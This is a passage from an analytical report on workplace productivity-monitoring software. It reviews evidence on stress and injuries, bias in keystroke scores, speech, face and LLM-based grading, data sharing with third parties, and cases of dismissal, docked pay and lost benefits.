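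Hertel-Fernandez also asked about health and safety, and compared people who said their employer monitored their productivity "all the time" with those who said it never did:

| Outcome | Monitored all the time | Never monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Works faster than is healthy or safe | 46% | 15% |
| Feels anxious at work all or some of the time | 53% | 41% |
| Injured at work in the past year | about 9% | about 4% |
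| Had an injury that needed medical attention | 7% | 2% |

The gap is much wider for pace than for anxiety, which suggests that speed contributes more to the problem than the discomfort of being watched. Adjusted for differences between workers and workplaces, the injury rates were 9.6 and 5.2 percent.

The injury result deserves some caution because only 7 percent of the sample, about 90 people, had been hurt at work, and fewer still had the more serious injuries. "Productivity monitoring" also includes the scanners that time warehouse pickers, who can hurt their backs lifting boxes under time pressure. It would be wrong to assume that software that counts an accountant's keystrokes carries the same risk.

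The most quoted figures on stress come from the American Psychological Association. The California Labor Lab's *The Impacts of Electronic Monitoring on Worker Mental Health* (2026) reports that 56 percent of monitored workers felt stressed at work, compared with 40 percent of unmonitored workers. Newswise reports that 26 percent of monitored workers felt they were not valued at work, compared with 17 percent of unmonitored workers. If about half the workers were monitored, the difference in stress would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.16, the same as the average Siegel and colleagues found in workplace studies.

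European workers show a much weaker link. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that the overall amount of monitoring had a correlation of only 0.04 with stress and −0.07 with autonomy. One reason may be that their measure includes swipe cards and time clocks, which many people have used for years without minding. These figures are only correlations from an exploratory analysis, although they appear under a heading that describes them as the "impact" of monitoring.

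The type of monitoring matters more than the total amount. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed the same European interviews and found that physical tracking was linked to less autonomy, more intense work, less flexible hours and more work at unsocial times, whether or not software also managed the workers. Monitoring of computer activity had only modest negative links with job quality, or none.

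That is one of the more favourable findings for employee monitoring software, and it comes from a very large sample, but it could understate the harm. The people under activity monitoring are mostly clerks, professionals and managers, who tend to have regular hours and reasonable pay. If the software made their jobs somewhat worse, those jobs might still look average compared with night shifts and long-haul driving. The category is also broad. Logging the websites people visit is milder than taking a screenshot every ten minutes and ranking staff by the results.

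### Purpose and a say in the matter

Some workers see benign purposes in monitoring. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 42 percent thought their organisation used the technology to protect health and safety, and 36 percent thought it was used to help people improve. Fewer thought it was used to discipline workers (31 percent) or to discourage them from discussing problems at work (18 percent).

Workers with different beliefs about the purpose of monitoring also reported very different experiences. Hertel-Fernandez found no link between monitoring and either excessive pace or injuries among workers who thought the purpose was safety or improvement. Among those who strongly agreed that it was for discipline, 57 percent said they worked too fast, compared with 14 percent of those who strongly disagreed. When workers were asked whether it was meant to discourage complaints, the figures were 67 and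 14 percent. These results support the distinction between developmental and controlling monitoring, but they rest on what workers believed about the purpose. A worker whose supervisor is always hurrying her may conclude that the tracking is there to punish her, even if the company bought it to prevent accidents.

GAO's 2025 review also found benefits where safety was the aim. Of 36 studies on physical health and safety, 13 found that digital surveillance could reduce the risk of injury, and four found that it increased the risk. The favourable examples are mostly purpose-built devices, such as wristbands that detect unsafe movements on building sites and steering-wheel sensors that detect drowsy drivers. Detecting a danger does not by itself prevent an injury. Of 38 studies on mental health, two found that workers felt safer under monitoring meant to protect them, while eight found harm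 from constant surveillance and six found harm from a lack of openness about it.

Giving workers a say might soften these effects, but the surveys offer only indirect evidence. In the survey of union members, those whose contracts covered monitoring were more likely to say they understood the tools and had some influence over technology at work. The contracts may have helped, but it is equally plausible that members who follow union business closely know more about both the contract and the software. About a quarter of members said they understood how tracking affected their job but had no meaningful input into the technology. The survey measured understanding and influence, but it doesn't show whether either one makes monitoring less stressful.

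Managers are more positive, though many have concerns. In the OECD survey, 60 percent of those using such tools said their decisions had improved, mainly because they had more information and could decide faster. Managers are not the best judges of their own decisions, however. Nearly two-thirds also reported at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable when the software led to a wrong decision (28 percent). Similar shares said that they could not follow the software's logic or that it did too little to protect workers' health.

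Almost two-thirds of managers also said that their firm consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, yet many Europeans say that nobody explicitly told them about the monitoring. The results may differ because the two surveys cover different countries and tools, but a firm can also consult a works council without individual employees hearing about it.

### Bad monitoring or bad jobs

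As with the field studies of stress, these links may arise because closely monitored jobs are often worse jobs anyway. Suppose a company has 100 warehouse workers and 100 office workers, and monitors 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. Sixty percent of the warehouse workers say they work too fast, whether or not anyone monitors them, and so do 15 percent of the office workers:

| | Monitored | Not monitored |
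|---|---|---|
| Warehouse workers who work too fast | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Office workers who work too fast | 3 of 20 | 12 of 80 |
| Total | 51 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Monitoring makes no difference to anyone here, yet monitored employees are twice as likely to say they work too fast. The gap is 27 percentage points, close to the 31 that Hertel-Fernandez found.

He tried to deal with this by adjusting for characteristics of workers and their workplaces, including industry, occupation, organisation size and whether there was a union. The gaps in pace and injuries remained, so the broad type of job is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the adjustment can't separate the effects of monitoring from those of the targets that come with it. If a warehouse uses scanners to enforce a very high quota, removing the scanners but keeping the quota might not prevent many injuries.

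Harm to workers can also lead to monitoring, if employers monitor most closely where people are already getting hurt. And because each worker reports both the monitoring and its supposed effects, her mood can affect both answers. An anxious employee may notice the tracking program's icon when a relaxed colleague has forgotten it, which would create a link between reported monitoring and anxiety even if both had the same software.

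Some of these problems would be fairly easy to fix. Researchers could use injury records and employers' own lists of their monitoring tools instead of relying on workers' memory for both. Hertel-Fernandez wants the US government to ask workers about monitoring and health in one of its regular household surveys, and to ask businesses about the same technologies separately. To get better evidence of cause and effect, researchers would also need to survey the same people before and after their employer installs the software.

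## What tests of the tools show about bias and data sharing

Workers rarely know when software misjudges them, so evidence of bias has to come mainly from direct tests of the tools. A test might compare a tool's results for different people who do the same work.

Monitoring can disadvantage a group of workers in three ways. The software may measure their work less accurately than other people's. An employer may monitor them more than others, even if the software measures everyone equally well. Or a manager may react more harshly to their scores than to the same scores from others. Testing the software can show whether it measures some groups less accurately, but not whom an employer chose to monitor or how managers responded to the scores.

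### Whom the formulas disadvantage

The vendors' published formulas suggest who is likely to score low. The examples here are inferences from the arithmetic, not tests of the products.

Imagine three people working for the same ten minutes. Carla types a 300-word email at 40 words a minute, which takes her seven and a half minutes. Dev has an injured wrist, so he dictates the same email, then spends the tenth minute typing 100 characters to correct 20 words. Mei has a motor impairment and uses a device that lets her press one key every four seconds. Suppose the programs ignore text that dictation software inserts, and Teramind's scale rises in proportion to keystrokes:

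| Product | Carla, who types | Dev, who dictates | Mei, one key every four seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitask | 75% | 10% | 100% |
| Upwork | 8 minutes of 10 | 1 minute of 10 | 10 minutes of 10 |
| Crossover | 86% | 29% | 43% |
| WebWork, default setting | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Hubstaff | 75% | 10% | 25% |
| Teramind | 100% | 17% | 25% |

Carla and Dev wrote the same email, but every product would score Dev far lower. Mei worked without a pause, and her score could range from 25 to 100 percent, depending on the product her employer bought.

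Someone who types steadily at 15 words a minute loses nothing under either formula, because a person reaches Crossover's keyboard cap at an average of six words a minute and Teramind's top score at twelve. The formulas mainly hurt people who type very slowly or who produce text without pressing keys.

Dev's 20 wrong words are realistic. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), ten of the thirteen dictation setups tested got between 3.9 and 9.5 percent of words wrong for English spoken in a quiet setting, or about 12 to 28 words in his email. Some did much worse when people whispered, as Dev might in a shared office. Zoom's error rate rose from 7.4 to 34.7 percent. At that rate he would have to retype about 100 words, and the extra typing would raise his Crossover score to match Carla's.

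Not every disability lowers the score. Blind people who use a screen reader usually navigate by keyboard, so they may press more keys than their colleagues. However, time spent listening to a document would count as inactive. An average for all disabled employees could hide both effects.

The tools treat breaks just as unevenly. Someone with back pain who stands up for five minutes every hour is away for 40 minutes in an eight-hour day. If InterGuard counted those minutes as inactive, she would score 120 points less than if she had spent them in a productive application. Teramind would record no idle time for her, because it starts counting only after ten minutes. But it would record 20 idle minutes for a colleague who was also away for 40 minutes, in two 20-minute breaks to express breast milk.

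An employer could adjust the scores of people like Dev, but only if it knows why the scores are low, which may require these workers to disclose a disability. The software may also limit what the employer can adjust. An employer using WebWork, for example, could not relax the sensitivity setting for Dev alone. According to HR Dive, GAO's 2025 review warned that flawed benchmarks and uncounted tasks could leave some workers with poor evaluations, lower pay or no job.

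### Speech recognition

Software that evaluates calls often turns speech into text first, so transcription errors can affect the evaluation. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine openly available speech-recognition models on recordings of Americans reading aloud. All nine had their highest error rates for Black speakers. The most accurate model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 8.5 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8 percent for white speakers. Differences in vocabulary cannot explain the gap, because everyone read the same sentences.

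Suppose a call-centre worker has to read out a ten-word legal notice, and the software marks her down unless all ten words appear in the transcript. If errors on each word are independent, software using Qwen3-1.7B would wrongly fail a Black worker 59 percent of the time and a white worker 25 percent of the time. The true gap should be smaller, because real errors tend to cluster and a sensible product would accept a near match. But an error rate that sounds low can still produce many wrong verdicts when a rule requires exact words.

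A smaller gap between two groups does not always mean better transcripts for the group that fares worse. Whisper-large-v3 had error rates of 10.2 percent for Black speakers and 9.4 percent for white speakers, a gap small enough to be due to chance, yet Black speakers would still get better transcripts from Qwen3-1.7B. If their employer ranks them against white colleagues, however, they might be better off with Whisper, because its error rates for the two groups are similar. But Whisper's error rate for the worst-served ethnic group was about three times that for the best-served one.

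In a second set of recordings, Whisper-large-v3 got 19.0 percent of words wrong for speakers with Indian accents and 7.5 percent for those with US accents. About half of its errors with Indian accents were words it had added. It transcribed one speaker's "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A manager who read such a transcript could reprimand someone for something she never said. An older, medium-sized version of Whisper got fewer words wrong for speakers with Indian accents (13.2 percent), so an upgrade could make a monitoring product less fair.

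Conditions common in call centres widened some of the gaps between accents. With moderate background noise, Qwen3-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8 to 11.3 percent for Indian accents but fell slightly for Canadian ones. Silence also widened a gap, as it might when an agent stops talking to look up an account. The smallest Whisper model's error rate was about three times as high for the worst-served accent as for the best-served one, and 15 times as high when Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence a quarter as long as the recording.

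Commercial speech recognition systems have shown similar gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 tests, systems from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM had average error rates of 20 percent for African American speakers and 15 percent for white speakers. That study had only 16 speakers, and the products have changed since. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests by the voice-AI company Hume AI, recognition systems had error rates about 2 to 8 percentage points higher for non-native English speakers. None of these studies tested a complete monitoring product, whose vendor may use a different model or correct the transcripts.

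### Faces and emotions

Some employers make workers log in with a face scan or stay on camera while they work. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) defines two kinds of error in face verification: a false match, which accepts the wrong person, and a false non-match, which rejects the right one. False non-matches are the greater risk to workers because they can lock them out or make them look absent.

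Recent figures by group for false matches come from forensic work, where an examiner compares a suspect's face with an image. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) gives these for one system's results on real faces:

| Group | False-match rate, compared with the median |
|---|---|
| Indian | 2.5 times |
| Southeast Asian | 2.1 times |
| East Asian | 1.2 times |
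| Black and Middle Eastern | 1.0 times |
| Latino | 0.7 times |
| White | 0.3 times |

Women had 2.5 times the false-match rate of men. In a workplace, these errors would make it easier for a colleague to clock in as an Indian employee than as a white one. They don't show that the system would lock Indian employees out more often. That could happen if a vendor made the system stricter to prevent false matches, because a stricter system also wrongly rejects more employees.

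Ethnic group is also only a rough guide to skin tone. The best-known result on skin tone comes from the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that the audit found error rates above 30 percent for darker-skinned women and near zero for lighter-skinned men. But the audited programs guessed people's gender, which is a different task from checking their identity.

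For workers, the most useful figure would be how often the software wrongly rejects faces from each group under ordinary webcam lighting. Small differences would add up over repeated checks. If a program checks a worker's face ten times a day for 230 days, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means about two wrong rejections a year, and a rate of 5 in 1,000 means more than eleven.

Emotion recognition has a more basic problem, because a frown may mean anger, concentration or discomfort in bright light. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a 2018 study in which two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, rated photographs of professional basketball players. Both rated Black players as showing more negative emotion than white players, and Face++ rated Black players as angrier even when they smiled as much as white players. Newer versions may do better or worse. The EU now bans most uses of emotion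 recognition at work.

Software that detects emotion in speech is also unreliable. Ayllon and colleagues compared how well 15 voice assistants identified a speaker's mood from a recording and from a transcript alone. Ten of the assistants did worse with the recording than with the transcript on natural-sounding scenarios, although ten did better with the recording on scripted ones. The study tested assistants that talk to customers rather than programs that score workers, but employers still have reason to be wary of a tone-analysis product that its vendor has tested only on scripted speech.

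### Accurate software, unequal use

Software with the same error rate for every group still harms one group more if employers use it more on that group. In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, 82 percent of Black workers and 65 percent of white workers reported electronic monitoring. If the software wrongly flagged 10 percent of monitored workers in each group every year, it would flag about 8 percent of all Black workers and 6.5 percent of white workers. A vendor could still truthfully say that its product had passed a bias test, because finding this gap requires knowing where employers have installed the software.

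The way an employer divides up work can have a similar effect. Managers told Lannie Duong, the pharmacist who often needed interpreters for her appointments, to spend less time with patients, according to the Associated Press. The software may have timed every appointment correctly, but if a clinic sends most patients who need interpreters to its bilingual or immigrant staff, those staff will look slow.

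### The same record, a different verdict

A manager may ask one of two employees with the same 35 percent activity rate whether she was in meetings, and send the other a warning. It is hard to prove that the manager is biased, since no two employees differ only in race or sex.

Researchers can test an AI model that evaluates workers for bias by changing one detail and running the evaluation again. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models this way on 3,000 real call-centre transcripts. They made versions that differed only in something that should not matter, such as the agent's name, a mention of a screen reader or the agent's past scores. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the agent had acknowledged the customer's concern. In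 one example, a model gave opposite answers about the same conversation depending on whether the agent had a woman's or a man's name.

The answer changed in 5.4 to 13.0 percent of pairs, depending on the model. Past performance had the largest effect, changing up to 16.4 percent of answers, so an agent who gets one unfair grade may then get worse grades for later calls. Telling the models to be fair helped only a little. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which sells call-centre software, so they had no obvious reason to make this kind of grading look bad.

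These rates show that the verdicts are unstable, but not which group is worse off. Suppose swapping a man's name for a woman's changes ten verdicts in 100. If five change in the woman's favour and five against her, women do no worse on average, though individual workers still get arbitrary grades. If one changes in her favour and nine against, women fail eight more calls per 100. Some of the changes may also have nothing to do with the name, because a language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice.

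### Are supervisors any fairer?

Supervisors can also be biased. A keystroke counter has no information about a worker's race, and personal dislike or favouritism doesn't affect its count. Its rules are also easier to inspect than a manager's reasoning. For workers with a prejudiced boss, even a crude score might be an improvement on the boss's judgment.

Some indirect evidence supports this reply. In earlier experiments, people worked harder under AI management when they expected a human manager to be biased. This result shows that they feared bias from a human, but it doesn't show how fair the software was. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues point out that human reviewers typically check less than 5 percent of calls and can be inconsistent and biased. With so few calls checked, luck can noticeably affect an agent's score. If an agent handles 80 percent of her calls well and a reviewer checks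 20 of her 400 calls in a month, her measured rate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points. If software checks all 400, the error from luck falls to about 2 points.

Checking more calls reduces only random error. If the software marks a worker down by five points because of her accent, it will do so however many calls it checks, and the larger sample will make the wrong score look more reliable. A biased product also affects every team that uses it, not just one team as a prejudiced supervisor would, though the vendor can correct it for all of them at once.

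Testing whether the software is fairer than supervisors would require software scores, supervisors' ratings and a measure of finished work for the same people. If two groups produce equally good work, but supervisors rate one of them eight points lower and the software scores it three points lower, the software is biased, but less so than the supervisors. The comparison would need to be repeated for different groups, because software might be fairer than supervisors to Black employees but less fair to people who dictate instead of typing.

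### Auditing an activity score

Comparing only average scores could mislead an auditor. Women might score lower than men because the company puts more of them in jobs with many phone calls. Equal averages could also hide bias if one group produced more work for the same score. An auditor would need to compare people in the same job whose finished work is equally good, and know which settings and application labels applied to each person. To check whether managers are biased, the auditor would also need records of who was warned, given a raise or dismissed at each score level.

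Few employers have enough staff to run this comparison. If scores within a job typically vary by 15 points, an auditor needs about 140 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a five-point gap. A company with 30 employees who dictate would probably miss it. Vendors could run larger comparisons because they hold data from many customers, but they may not know which workers are disabled and would need a lawful way to find out.

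A direct test for disability bias would be cheaper and more informative. A tester could complete the same tasks using a keyboard, dictation software, a screen reader and an eye tracker in turn, then compare the scores. A vendor could do this before releasing the product, without any personal data about employees. The test would also check the assumptions behind Dev's and Mei's scores.

### Where the data goes

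A wrong score could do more lasting harm if it reached the worker's next employer. In *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (May 2026), Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues reported what nine platforms send to outside companies. They tested Hubstaff, Time Doctor 2, Monitask, When I Work, Deputy, VeriClock, Apploye, Buddy Punch and Desklog, but not Teramind, ActivTrak or WorkSmart.

The researchers signed up as an employer on each platform, created worker accounts and logged in as a worker. They used HTTP Toolkit, a program that intercepts internet traffic, to record what data the websites and apps sent and where, according to Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers' information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026). They compared the results with the vendors' privacy policies and terms of service.

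| What the study examined | Result |
|---|---|
| Platforms that sent names, email addresses or other identifying data to third parties | 9 of 9 |
| Separate instances of such sharing | 121 |
| Outside domains that received data about online activity | 145 in total, 14 to 54 per platform |
| Platforms able to track precise location in the background | 3 of 9 |
| Platforms that can require access to motion sensors to clock in | 3 of 9 |
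| Vendors that named recipients in their policies or terms | 2 of 9 |

The 121 instances are data flows that the researchers recorded from their own test accounts, so they don't measure how many workers are affected. Seventy-six came from managers' accounts and 45 from workers' accounts. Kaplan and colleagues found far more sharing in web browsers than in mobile apps. Some platforms sent a worker's email address to as many as six companies. Companies that received workers' email addresses included Microsoft, Facebook and ZoomInfo, which sells business data.

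The activity data included internet addresses, device details and web pages visited. The 145 domains belong to fewer than 145 companies, since Google owns at least two of them. Some belong to services with an ordinary business purpose, such as the payment processor Stripe. Northeastern University announced that the platforms shared data with "hundreds of outside data brokers and big tech companies", which goes further than the findings.

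Only two of the vendors, Hubstaff and Time Doctor, named the companies that receive data, and their lists left out some of the recipients that the researchers observed. Workers could not have learned from the policies where their email addresses were going.

Deputy's chief technology officer disputed the results, saying the researchers had apparently confused marketing cookies on the company's public website with its secure employee app (Feiner, 2026, *Meta and Google get data from the app your boss uses*). Nguyen replied that the researchers had followed a worker's whole path from the website through the login, and that names, email addresses and company names went to third parties whenever anyone used the app. Marketing cookies could explain some of the 145 domains, but if Nguyen's description is right, they don't explain why the app itself sends out names.

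Some vendors may not have intended to share all of this data. Developers often build apps from ready-made components, and Firebase Crashlytics, a common crash-reporting tool, sends data to Google by default, according to heise online's *Study shows*. Developers can turn this off, but it is unclear how many do.

### After the data leaves

The study shows what data the platforms sent, but not what the recipients did with it. Traffic to a help-desk company looks much the same as traffic to an advertising company. The help-desk company may need a worker's email address to answer her question, and may use it for nothing else, while the advertising company has less need to know where she works.

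The findings don't list screenshots, keystroke counts or productivity scores among the data that reached outside companies. Three platforms had features for tracking workers' location in the background, but the researchers did not observe an employer using them to follow someone home.

The risk comes mainly from combining records. "Data append" services take an email address and add other information about its owner, such as a home address and phone number. A broker with access to both this information and workplace data could link a worker's employer and working hours to her shopping habits. Feiner reports that the researchers warn this could feed a "shadow 'worker reputation economy'" that follows people after they leave a job. They have not shown that one exists. Northeastern University's *Future Research* lists among its open questions what data brokers do with workplace data and whether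 workers can see and correct their productivity scores.

Researchers could trace some of these uses by giving each invented worker a new email address and using it on only one platform. If advertisements began to arrive at that address, or a broker offered it for sale with the name of the invented employer, the data must have come through that platform. If neither happened, that would be weaker evidence that the data had not been shared, because companies can build profiles from data without contacting the person.

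## What case records show about discipline, pay and benefits

Evidence that employers have docked pay or dismissed people because of monitoring comes from court files, press investigations and interviews with workers. A tribunal hears both sides before it decides what happened, but a lawsuit complaint contains only the plaintiff's account. A worker who talks to a newspaper also gives one side, and the employer may respond briefly through a spokesperson or not at all.

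### A dismissal that reached a tribunal

*Besse v. Reach CPA Inc* (2023), a Civil Resolution Tribunal decision, describes how Karlee Besse lost her job working from home as an accountant for a Canadian firm. In February 2022 she began meeting her manager every week. She said she had asked for the meetings because she felt unproductive. That month the firm installed TimeCamp, a time-tracking program, on her work laptop. In March the firm became concerned about a timesheet entry for a file she had not worked on, and its principal compared her timesheets with a month of TimeCamp data. He found that 50.76 hours she had reported as work did not appear as work in the data. That is about a quarter of her time, if she worked eight-hour days. The firm dismissed her on 29 March.

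Besse claimed unpaid wages and a month's severance pay, and the firm counterclaimed for the missing hours. She said she had done much of the work on paper, which TimeCamp could not record, and had not told the firm because she was afraid of its reaction. The firm replied that TimeCamp also logged her printing, and that she had printed far too few pages to have worked that way. It added that she would eventually have had to enter the results into its software, and that the log showed no sign that she had. When her boss confronted her, Besse had also told him that she had "plugged time to files that I didn't touch". She later said she was telling him what she thought he wanted to hear.

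The tribunal found that she had committed time theft and that the firm had just cause to dismiss her. It rejected her claims and ordered her to pay the firm:

| Reason | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Wages and payroll contributions for the missing hours | $1,506.34 |
| Rest of an advance for equipment and course fees | $1,096.73 |
| Interest and tribunal fees | $153.82 |
| Total | $2,756.89 |

The firm had already kept her last paycheck, $1,806.27, to cover part of the advance, so most of the money exchanged was unrelated to the tracking.

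This case has the most detailed findings of fact of any here, and they favour the employer. They come from a small-claims tribunal that decided on written submissions. Besse had no lawyer and did not dispute how the firm had sorted her activities into work and personal use. The firm had to prove her misconduct, but once the tribunal had accepted the log, she needed evidence that she had worked during the hours it left blank, and reading on paper seldom leaves such evidence. Without the printing record and her own admission, the blank hours would have been much weaker proof.

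TimeCamp also recorded which files she opened, so the firm could compare them with the files on her timesheets. The firm could not have learned from a keystroke-based score that she billed time to a file she never opened.

### Pay by the approved card

An employer can also use the record to withhold pay. Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025) say in *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* that a growing number of employers track productivity digitally and that some pay only for time they consider productive. The report, written for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights, gives no count of these employers.

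Under one such pay system, the employer pays only for the ten-minute timecards it approves. At $60 an hour, each card is worth $10 and an eight-hour day of 48 cards is worth $480. If the employer rejects five cards a day, the worker loses $50, or about 10 percent of her daily pay, and in effect earns $53.75 an hour. Over 230 working days, she would lose $11,500. To get 48 cards approved at the same rejection rate, she would have to work almost nine hours a day.

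The same rejection rate harms low-paid workers more. A worker on $7.50 an hour who had five of 48 cards rejected would earn about $6.72 for each hour worked, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

Rejecting the cards is fair if the worker spent those 50 minutes watching a film, because she did no work. But if she was reading a contract on paper, the employer got $50 of work for nothing. The activity counts may look the same in both cases. The employer decides which happened and keeps the money if it rejects the cards, so it has a reason to reject doubtful ones. The firm that holds the bond in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model has a similar incentive.

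Crossover, which makes WorkSmart, faced a lawsuit over pay in a Texas federal court in May 2021. Carol Kraemer sued Crossover, ESW Capital and Trilogy Enterprises under the federal wage law. JD Supra's *Wage and Hour Around the Corner* says she alleged unpaid off-the-clock work, and uses the case as an example of what can happen when monitoring software misses work done away from the screen.

Kraemer proposed to sue on behalf of other workers too. Each worker has to consent in writing in this kind of case, and the docket in PacerMonitor's *Kraemer v. Crossover Market, LLC et al* (2021) lists only her consent. All three companies filed answers. In November both sides asked the judge to dismiss the case "with prejudice", which bars Kraemer from bringing the same claims again, and he closed it five days later. The parties may have settled, but the docket gives no terms. The court never ruled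 on her allegation that Crossover had underpaid her.

Using software to dock pay for breaks creates a similar problem. US employers generally have to pay for breaks of up to 20 minutes, according to JD Supra. By default, Teramind reports a 15-minute absence as five idle minutes. An employer that withheld pay for idle time would therefore dock five minutes' pay for a break that it usually has to pay for in full.

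Employers can cut workers' paid hours without recording their activity. Tippett, Alexander and Eigen (2017) examined 13 common timekeeping programs and found that employers could use them to set rules that deduct time automatically, and to disguise edits to the record. Suppose a program deducts half an hour for lunch every day, and a nurse on $30 an hour works through lunch twice a week. She loses $30 a week, or $1,380 over 46 weeks. The study does not show how many employers used the programs this way.

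Workers can also lose time at the end of a shift. One call-centre worker quoted by Tung and colleagues said that if someone's shift ended at one and they were still finishing paperwork at ten past, the system might put through another call. It is unclear from the quotation whether the employer paid for the extra time.

A detailed record can also help a worker claim unpaid hours. According to Law360's page tracking the lawsuit *Kraemer v. Crossover Market, LLC et al* (2021), worker advocates say tracking can lead to underpayment, while employers' lawyers say it can help resolve wage disputes. In a law review article, Kelley (2023) expects well-designed AI timekeeping to benefit workers and employers, but warns that AI has upset the traditional understanding of which hours employers have to pay for. It is easier to use a log to settle when someone worked than to settle whether their reading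 counted as work.

### Ratings and points in health care

The best-known press investigation of productivity scores appeared in The New York Times in August 2022. Becker's summarises its reporting on two health companies in *UnitedHealth Group, Allina Health criticized for digital employee monitoring practices*.

A UnitedHealth employee said the company tracked the keystrokes of social workers and therapists. If they stopped typing, the software marked them "idle" and then "derelict", even when they were talking to a patient in person or visiting a drug treatment centre. The company ranked social workers from 1 to 5 by how active they were, and the employee said keyboard activity affected their pay. Employees in the insurance division described similar practices.

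Clinicians would understandably object, because a therapist who sees five patients for 50 minutes each spends more than half of an eight-hour day away from the keyboard. The employee who spoke to the Times struggled to explain to colleagues with master's degrees why the company was counting their keystrokes.

A spokesperson for Optum, part of UnitedHealth, confirmed that the company monitors employees but did not say how many. The spokesperson added that the company knew no single measure could fully assess a person's performance. That reply does not show how much a low rating affects an employee. Several employees have reported that keystrokes affected pay, but proving it would require the rating formula and the pay records of people with different ratings.

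Hospice chaplains at Allina Health in Minneapolis had to estimate each morning how many "productivity points" they would earn that day, and they got a computer-generated score in the evening. Chaplains said their job security depended on the points, so they changed whom they visited, where and for how long. One described making "spiritual care drive-bys", in which the chaplain could look in on a sleeping patient, ask the nurse whether there were any concerns, and count it as a visit.

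Allina's points measured something closer to the job than keystrokes do, because a hospice wants its chaplains to visit patients. But one chaplain said the visits that earned points were not always to the patients who needed to be seen. If so, the points sometimes rewarded the wrong visits, as Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts when an employer rewards only the part of the job it can measure.

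Allina said it was extremely proud of its hospice care and considered the points a success because patient satisfaction and employee engagement scores had improved. Those scores are relevant, and the chaplains' accounts do not refute them. But satisfaction can rise for many reasons, and the average score can improve even if a few frightened patients see less of a chaplain. To judge whether the points worked, Allina would have to compare patients with similar needs before and after the policy, including those too ill to answer a survey.

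### Pay set from data about the worker

Docking cuts pay for work already done. Employers can also use data to decide how much to offer a particular person, which critics call a surveillance wage. Tung and colleagues worry most about a version in which an algorithm offers the lowest pay to the people who seem most in need of work.

Suppose two equally qualified nurses find shifts through an app. One has accepted every offer within a minute, even the badly paid ones, perhaps because she has rent due on Friday, while the other often declines. If the app offers the first nurse $32 an hour and the second $40 for the same 12-hour shift, the first earns $96 less and will not find out unless they compare offers.

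Under performance pay, by contrast, the second nurse would earn more only if she did more or better work. The first nurse's lower pay also doesn't depend on a wrong score, since she earns less the more accurately the software predicts what she will accept.

Tung and colleagues say that many people who work through apps are already paid this way, and that Uber and DoorDash pay workers different rates for the same work. Different rates alone do not show that a company has estimated how badly each driver needs money, because offers may also depend on the time, the place and the number of drivers nearby. Researchers could test this by having drivers with different histories wait in the same spot and comparing their offers for the same trip.

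The other example is ShiftKey, an app on which nurses in effect bid against each other by entering the lowest hourly wage they would take. This may well push wages down, but it doesn't require monitoring, because the nurses state the wage themselves.

These examples come from app-based work, but an office employer could in principle use activity data in a similar way. If a worker's activity rate jumps after a poor review, for instance, her manager might conclude that she fears losing her job and would accept a smaller raise. This scenario is speculative, but it shows why a keystroke record might matter in a pay negotiation even if the employer never uses it to judge performance. UC Riverside's *Protecting Workers in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that legislators in Colorado and Illinois have drafted bills against pay based on surveillance data.

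### How a record can cost someone benefits

There are several ways in which monitoring could cost a worker benefits, and the evidence for them is uneven:

| What the worker could lose | How monitoring could contribute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A bonus or raise | A low score brings down her rating | UnitedHealth employees said keyboard activity affected pay |
| Health insurance | Docked time takes her below the minimum hours | Arithmetic only |
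| Employee benefits in general | The company monitors her closely but treats her as a contractor | Good on contractor status, weak on the role of monitoring |
| Severance pay | The employer uses the record to prove misconduct | A tribunal decision, in Besse's case |
| Unemployment benefits | Docking lowers the wages that the benefit is based on, or the employer uses the record to contest the claim | Argument only |

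A small scoring error can cost a worker her whole bonus, because bonuses often depend on a threshold. If everyone rated 3 or above gets $4,000, a worker whose score falls just below 3 because of an error gets nothing.

Rejected cards can also put a worker below the hours threshold for benefits. Large US employers generally have to offer health insurance to staff who average at least 30 hours a week. If someone works 32 hours a week and the employer rejects five of every 48 cards, her payroll record shows fewer than 29 hours. She could argue that the rejected hours should count because she worked them, but she would first have to notice the problem and get the record corrected.

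Contractors usually have no such benefits to lose. Vardi (2019), in *Software Sweatshop*, reported that Crossover wanted engineers who could commit to 40 or 50 hours a week, but only as contractors. Monitoring software makes this easier because a company can closely supervise people from a distance without employing them. A programmer in Brazil would not qualify for US unemployment insurance anyway, and her realistic alternative may be a worse job at home. An American working the same hours under the same supervision has a stronger complaint, because she could qualify for that insurance if she were an employee.

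The US Department of Labor (2023) sued Arise Virtual Solutions for back wages and damages, alleging that the company had wrongly classified more than 22,000 workers as independent contractors. The allegation concerns the workers' legal status and pay rather than monitoring, so it doesn't show that monitoring caused any loss of pay. Close monitoring may help such workers in court, since a company that times every pause will find it harder to argue that its workers run their own businesses.

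Tung and colleagues point out that unemployment benefits depend on past wages, so docked pay can lower them. Suppose a state pays half of a worker's previous wage. Someone who earned $800 a week would get $400, but if docking had cut her pay by a tenth, she would get $360. Over 20 weeks out of work, she would lose $800 in benefits on top of the docked pay. They infer this from how the benefit works and do not describe an actual case.

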